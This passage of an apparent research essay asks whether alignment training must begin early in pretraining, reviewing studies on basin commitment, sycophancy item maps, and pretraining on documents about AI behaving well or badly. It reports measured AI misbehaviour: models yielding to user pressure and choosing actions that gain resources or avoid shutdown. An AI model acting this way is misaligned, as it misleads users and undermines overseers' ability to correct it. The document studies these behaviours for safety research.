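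Collecting more responses per sibling reduces the number of siblings needed to detect real differences between them. Suppose models give in to a user's objection on 30% of prompts. With 500 responses per sibling, sampling noise alone has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. If the true rates also vary by 2 points from sibling to sibling, the measured scores will vary by 2.8 points, or 1.4 times the sampling noise, and detecting this would take more than 20 siblings. With 5,000 responses, sampling noise falls to 0.65 points and the measured scores vary by 2.1 points, more than three times the noise, so four siblings would probably be enough.

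Four siblings would only show that the trait varies, though. The standard deviation estimated from them would have an uncertainty of about 40%, and reducing this to 25% would take nine siblings. A trait that appears in only a few runs would require even more, for the same reason that a small second basin does.

Testing many traits also creates false alarms. With 20 traits and a 5% significance level, one on average would seem to vary by chance even if none did. The experimenter could choose two or three main traits before training any siblings and treat the others as exploratory. A surprising result among the exploratory traits would need to be checked in a second set of siblings, preferably from another parent run.

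## Does early commitment mean alignment training must come early?

Developers usually leave most alignment training until after pretraining, when they teach a model to act as an assistant and to refuse harmful requests. If pretraining settles into one basin long before then, some of the traits they want to shape may already be hard to change. The argument for acting earlier has three premises:

1. Pretraining commits to a basin early in the run.
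2. The basin fixes how the finished model behaves in ways that matter for safety, such as whether it deceives users or gives in to pressure.
3. Later training can't easily move the model out of that basin.

If all three hold, developers should intervene before the run commits, for example by adding documents about good conduct to the pretraining text from the first step. Several experiments from 2026 tested such interventions, but none measured when the models committed, so they provide only indirect evidence about the argument.

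### Reshuffled text and different text

The evidence for early commitment still comes mostly from image classifiers and, more weakly, from DiLoCo. Nobody has published loss barriers for a sweep of siblings in language model pretraining, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found no sudden drop when they measured disagreement between siblings.

Even clear evidence of early basin commitment wouldn't show that alignment training must come early, because the sibling test only reshuffles the text, while a safety intervention changes the mixture. If a run commits at 10% and a sibling spawned later is trained on text in which one document in a hundred describes an AI system behaving well, we can't predict from the sibling test where that sibling will end up. The argument therefore depends on data commitment, and the OLMo-2-1B experiment, in which the last 1% of the text still mattered, counts against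 that.

Training on safety documents before commitment could also backfire. In Kwok and colleagues' classifiers, changing a single weight at initialization was enough to send a run to a different basin. Safety documents in the first few hundred steps would probably change the basin too, but so would any other documents, and the new basin might not be safer. After commitment, sibling runs trained on the same safety documents should respond more alike, so a developer could learn more from a single test run.

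### Which questions make a model give in

Juneja and colleagues found that copies of BERT in different basins relied on different shortcuts, which is the best support for the premise that the basin fixes behavior. Chang and colleagues' result on refusals also suggests this, but they compared separate pretraining runs, which differ in much more than their basin.

Huang and Cai's sycophancy study, from October 2026, is the most direct evidence against the premise. They followed 741 checkpoints from 30 open model lineages, each running from a base model to a released one. They gave every checkpoint 240 short first-person accounts, including one by someone who baked peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They planted a verdict of "wrong" or "acceptable" on each account and measured the effect of a user's disagreement in the way described earlier.

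The jump in sycophancy during OLMo-3 7B's middle phase was an average over all the accounts. The full list of 240 effects, which Huang and Cai call an item map, shows where a model is sycophantic. Two checkpoints with the same average can have very different maps.

To compare maps, they first predicted a later model's map from an earlier checkpoint's answers without pressure. They then added the earlier checkpoint's map to the prediction and scored that map by the share of the remaining squared error it removed. If the error fell from 100 to 60, the score would be 0.40. A score of 0 means the earlier map adds nothing, and 1 means adding it makes the prediction perfect.

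OLMo-3 7B was pretrained in three stages. Through the end of the middle stage, the score for predicting the finished base model's map (the pattern of accounts on which it gives in) never rose above 0.15. Neighboring checkpoints late in that stage had similar maps, but the base model kept little of their pattern (0.11). The score rose mainly in the last stage, reaching 0.65 at step 9,000, so the base model's map formed very late in pretraining.

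If OLMo-3 committed to a basin in the first fifth of its run, its answers still changed afterward. A weaker version of the premise could still be true, in which early commitment determines where a run ends up but not how it behaves along the way, since all siblings would later read the same last stage of text. Testing this would require more than a single run, because an experimenter would have to spawn siblings during the first stage and check whether their finished maps matched.

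Post-training is a bigger problem for the premise. Across six released models, the base model's map scored at most 0.15 at predicting the released model's response to stated opinions. The checkpoint after the released model's own preference training scored 0.85 to 0.98, while models post-trained differently from the same base scored at most 0.44. Hermes-3 and Meta's instruction-tuned model both started from Llama-3.1 8B, but on the peanut account, the user's opinion raised the probability of dropping the verdict from 0.12 to 0.94 in Hermes-3 and from 0.49 to 0.60 in Meta's model.

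This is compatible with Chang and colleagues' result. Differences between pretraining runs remain visible when post-training is identical, but a different post-training recipe can produce different behavior from the same base model. If the basin fixed behavior, different recipes could do this only by moving the models into different basins, which would mean that later training can move a model out of its basin.

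The scores understate pretraining's contribution because they leave out whatever the answers without pressure already predict. On three post-training routes that Huang and Cai examined, the unpressured answers of pretraining checkpoints explained up to 45% of the variation in the released model's map. For five OLMo-3 models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without supervised fine-tuning, the base model's map scored 0.33 to 0.94. How much of the pattern survives evidently depends on the post-training. Sycophancy is also only one trait, and others may settle earlier.

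### What late documents can still change

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) cites Ji and colleagues (2025) as support for the premise that later training can't easily change a model's behaviour. Ji and colleagues found that language models resist further training and drift back towards tendencies from pretraining, an effect known as alignment elasticity.

Tice and colleagues tested whether text about AI systems shapes how a model acts when told it is an AI assistant. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining, a final stage with longer and higher-quality documents. Two of the models were also trained on synthetic documents about AI systems facing high-stakes choices, which made up about 1% of their text. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.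 For another model, they filtered out most discussion of AI.

The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. The misaligned action would typically help an AI system gain resources or avoid being shut down. The team generated thousands of documents for each scenario in one set and none for the other. The table shows the percentage of misaligned choices before post-training.

| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
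|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Added documents about AI behaving badly | 51 | 40 |
| Added documents about AI behaving well | 9 | 6 |

Every model then went through the same post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and preference training on 270,000 pairs of answers. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI. The benefit of those documents therefore lasted through fairly standard post-training.

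Post-training reversed the harm from pretraining on documents about badly behaved AI. Afterward, the model pretrained on them made fewer misaligned choices than the model pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target.

Two more models received the good documents late, continuing from the ordinary model's checkpoint at 500 billion tokens. One trained on 0.5 billion synthetic tokens during midtraining. The other finished midtraining and then trained on another billion tokens, half of them synthetic. Before post-training, adding the documents late reduced misaligned choices more than adding them throughout the run. After post-training, the rate of misaligned choices was 13.2% for the model that received documents throughout and 15.2% for the one trained on the extra billion tokens, which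 had received only about a tenth as much synthetic text.

These late documents arrived after more than 90% of the run. If the run had committed in its first fifth, the argument implies that they came far too late, yet they worked nearly as well. If it had not committed, the argument's first premise is false for this model. Either way, these choices did not require an early start.

The scenarios closely resemble the synthetic documents, so the late models may have learned a narrow lesson about that kind of question. The content of the documents also mattered a good deal, since in a separate comparison, stories with friendly AI characters reduced misaligned choices much less than the synthetic documents did. Tice and colleagues trained only one model per condition, so a two-point gap between start times could easily be due to chance.

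### Starting partway through the run

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens and varied when a safety intervention began. For the intervention, they rewrote harmful web pages to explain why the content was dangerous, turned the most harmful pages into requests paired with refusals, and scattered a special marker through harmful text so that the model would learn to associate the two. The intervention began at the start of the run, after 20% of it or after 60%, and a fourth model never received it. Until the intervention began, each model was trained only on text that a filter had judged safe.

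They tested the models right after pretraining, after instruction tuning that included safety examples, and after one further pass of fine-tuning on school mathematics, since even harmless fine-tuning can erode refusals. They generated responses either with standard sampling, which draws each token from the ten most probable, or with SafeBeam, which keeps ten candidate continuations and repeatedly discards the half most likely to produce the harm marker next. The table shows which start times gave the safest model.

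| Test | Standard sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| Attacks that add optimized text to a request | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

Under standard sampling, the model that never received the intervention was the least safe after pretraining. Starting the intervention from the beginning did not hurt capabilities. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 37.2% for the earliest start, 36.7% for the 20% start and 35.6% for the 60% start.

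Sam and colleagues hypothesize that early safety text may interfere with learning basic language skills and leave the model with shallow rules, whereas a model that already understands language can absorb the same text more deeply. They also hypothesize that more exposure would strengthen the link between harmful content and the marker, which SafeBeam needs to be reliable. However, the advantage of starting SafeBeam early reversed under the strongest attacks (last row of the table).

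ResNet-50 committed 20% of the way through its run. If this language model did the same, both delayed starts came at or after commitment, and the argument implies they should have done worst, but they did best under standard sampling. However, the commitment step of these models is unknown, and the error bars on the attack results appear to cover five rounds of sampling from each model rather than repeated pretraining.

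### Values from the first token

The strongest evidence for an early start comes from *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote a constitution of 35 articles covering honesty, harm, autonomy and other topics. Another model then wrote short first-person reflections on about a tenth of the pretraining documents, in the voice of an assistant that held those values. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the text in the larger of the two experiments, which trained models with 3 billion weights on 500 billion tokens.

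The token-zero model trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, while the midtraining model trained on the same reflections only in the last tenth of the run. Both then received the same fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations, with answers in the same voice.

On moral dilemmas that the training text did not target, the token-zero model chose the risky action 19 percentage points less often than the midtraining model. It also scored 14 points higher on difficult questions about the constitution. In the smaller experiment, with 1.7 billion weights and 100 billion tokens, the gaps were only about 4 and 7 points. The token-zero model ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the midtraining model and the models without reflections put learning and creativity first. But the midtraining model matched or slightly beat the token-zero model at resisting jailbreaks (prompts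 designed to get around a model's refusals).

The differences in values lasted through several kinds of later training. Minder and colleagues removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The token-zero model still cited such articles 21% as often as it did after full fine-tuning, while a model without reflections never cited them. After further training on 60,000 chemistry examples, every model did worse on both measures of values, but the token-zero model still scored highest. Refusals were much more fragile. The chemistry training raised the success rate of direct harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and adding 3,000 safety examples to that training brought it back down to 2%.

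This pattern fits the argument better than any other result so far, at least for values, because an early start instilled priorities that a late start did not. But the gain on the moral dilemmas appeared only when the fine-tuning answers matched the style and values of the reflections, so an ordinary post-training recipe could have hidden it.

Three other differences between the models could explain part of the gap. Most annotated documents took up a whole training sequence each, so the midtraining stage lasted about 73,000 steps, compared with 25,000 for the stage it replaced. The learning rate fell to zero during that stage, so the midtraining model learned from the reflections in smaller updates. It also learned to predict only the reflections in that stage, having learned the documents earlier. In a test at the smaller scale, Minder and colleagues kept the reflections from the first token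 but did not train on the harmful documents around them. The model then did little better on the constitution questions than one with no reflections at all, so learning a document and its reflection together may matter more than learning them early.

The token-zero model was also trained on reflections throughout the run, so its advantage could come from spreading them out rather than from starting early. If the run committed at 10%, about 90% of the reflections came after commitment. The experiment tested no start times between 0 and 90%, so it can't show where the advantage begins to fade.

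### Separating timing from dose

When an intervention starts early and continues to the end, the model reads more safety text than it would after a late start. The three studies differ in how far they avoid this:

| Study | Start of the safety text | Amount, relative to the earliest start | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam and colleagues | 0, 20 or 60% of the run | About 100, 80 or 40% | Later starts follow a period of filtered text |
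| Tice and colleagues | 0 or 91% of the run, or an extra stretch at the end | 100, 9 or 9% | Half of the extra stretch is safety text, compared with 1% in the other two |
| Minder and colleagues | 0 or 90% of the run | Equal | Later start has smaller steps, more of them, and no training on the annotated documents |

Sam and colleagues acknowledge the problem but reply that models with more safety text were not consistently safer, so timing must matter too. That doesn't follow, because the effect of dose alone could rise and then fall. Suppose the safety gain equals 4d(1 − d), where d is the dose as a fraction of the largest one. The four models, with doses of 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0, would then gain 0, 0.64, 0.96 and 0. The models that first saw safety text 20% and 60% of the way through pretraining would gain the most even if timing had no effect. This formula is only an illustration, but it shows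 why isolating the effect of timing requires an experiment with a fixed dose.

If every model reads the same amount of safety text, spread from the point where that text is introduced to the end of the run, models that start later read it at a higher density. The experiment then varies density as well as timing. An experimenter can avoid this by giving every model the same documents at the same density, in a window of the same length, and changing only when the window begins.

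The effect of recency is harder to remove. A model retains the effects of safety text better when it was trained on that text recently than when it saw it at the beginning, which may be why late insertion had the largest effect on Tice and colleagues' models before post-training. Testing every model again after identical post-training would reduce this advantage but not eliminate it.

### A fixed-dose experiment around the commitment step

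No published experiment combines a fixed dose with a measured commitment step. One could use the larger recipe from Minder and colleagues, whose learning rate stays constant from step 3,000 until the last tenth of the run, so that safety text at different times has the same step size. It would proceed like this:

1. Train a parent model on ordinary text and find its commitment step with the sibling sweep described earlier, using four siblings at each of the six spawn points.
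2. Choose start points from the sweep on both sides of the commitment step. If the barrier disappears between 5% and 10% of the run, they could be 1, 2, 10, 20 and 50%.
3. At each start point, spawn four treated siblings. For the next 1% of the run, replace a tenth of their text with the same 0.5 billion tokens of safety documents. After that, they read only ordinary text.
4. Match each treated sibling with an untreated one from the sweep that reads the ordinary text in the same order.
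5. Give every model identical post-training, then a short round of harmless fine-tuning, and run the behavioral tests after each stage.
6. Measure the loss barrier between each treated sibling and its untreated match before post-training.

Measuring the barrier in the last step would test whether the basin determines behavior. If the safety text made a treated sibling behave differently from its match while both stayed in the same basin, there would be less reason to start alignment training early.

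Comparing behavior across start points would then help to separate the possible explanations:

| Effect of the safety text on behavior after post-training | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Strong before the commitment step, weak after it | The argument for early intervention is right |
| Falls steadily with later starts | Earlier is better, for reasons other than commitment |
| About the same at every start | The amount of safety text matters and its timing doesn't |
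| Grows with later starts | Recent text has more influence |

An experiment with four treated and four untreated models at each start point has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.4 times the standard deviation across runs. It could detect a gap of 19 points, like the one Minder and colleagues found, if that standard deviation were no more than about 8 points. To detect a gap of 2 points, like the one between start times in Tice and colleagues' post-trained models, the standard deviation would have to be below about 0.8 points.

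The treated siblings would take as much compute as 16.7 full runs, and the sweep 20.5. Minder and colleagues report 6,300 GPU-hours for a full run with 3 billion weights, so the total would be about 234,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $530,000 at the $2.25 hourly price used earlier. Their smaller recipe would cost about $66,000, but the gap on moral dilemmas was only 4 points at that scale, so a null result there would mean little. Adding a group trained on the same documents spread evenly over the whole run would take four more full runs and would show whether spacing matters.

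A sharp drop in the effect of safety text at the commitment step could still be a coincidence, because other things also change early in training. The experimenter could check by moving the commitment step. A longer warm-up made Kwok and colleagues' classifiers stable sooner, and it might do the same for a small language model. If commitment came earlier and the drop moved with it, the case that commitment causes the drop would be much more convincing. If the drop stayed at the same step, commitment would probably not be its cause.
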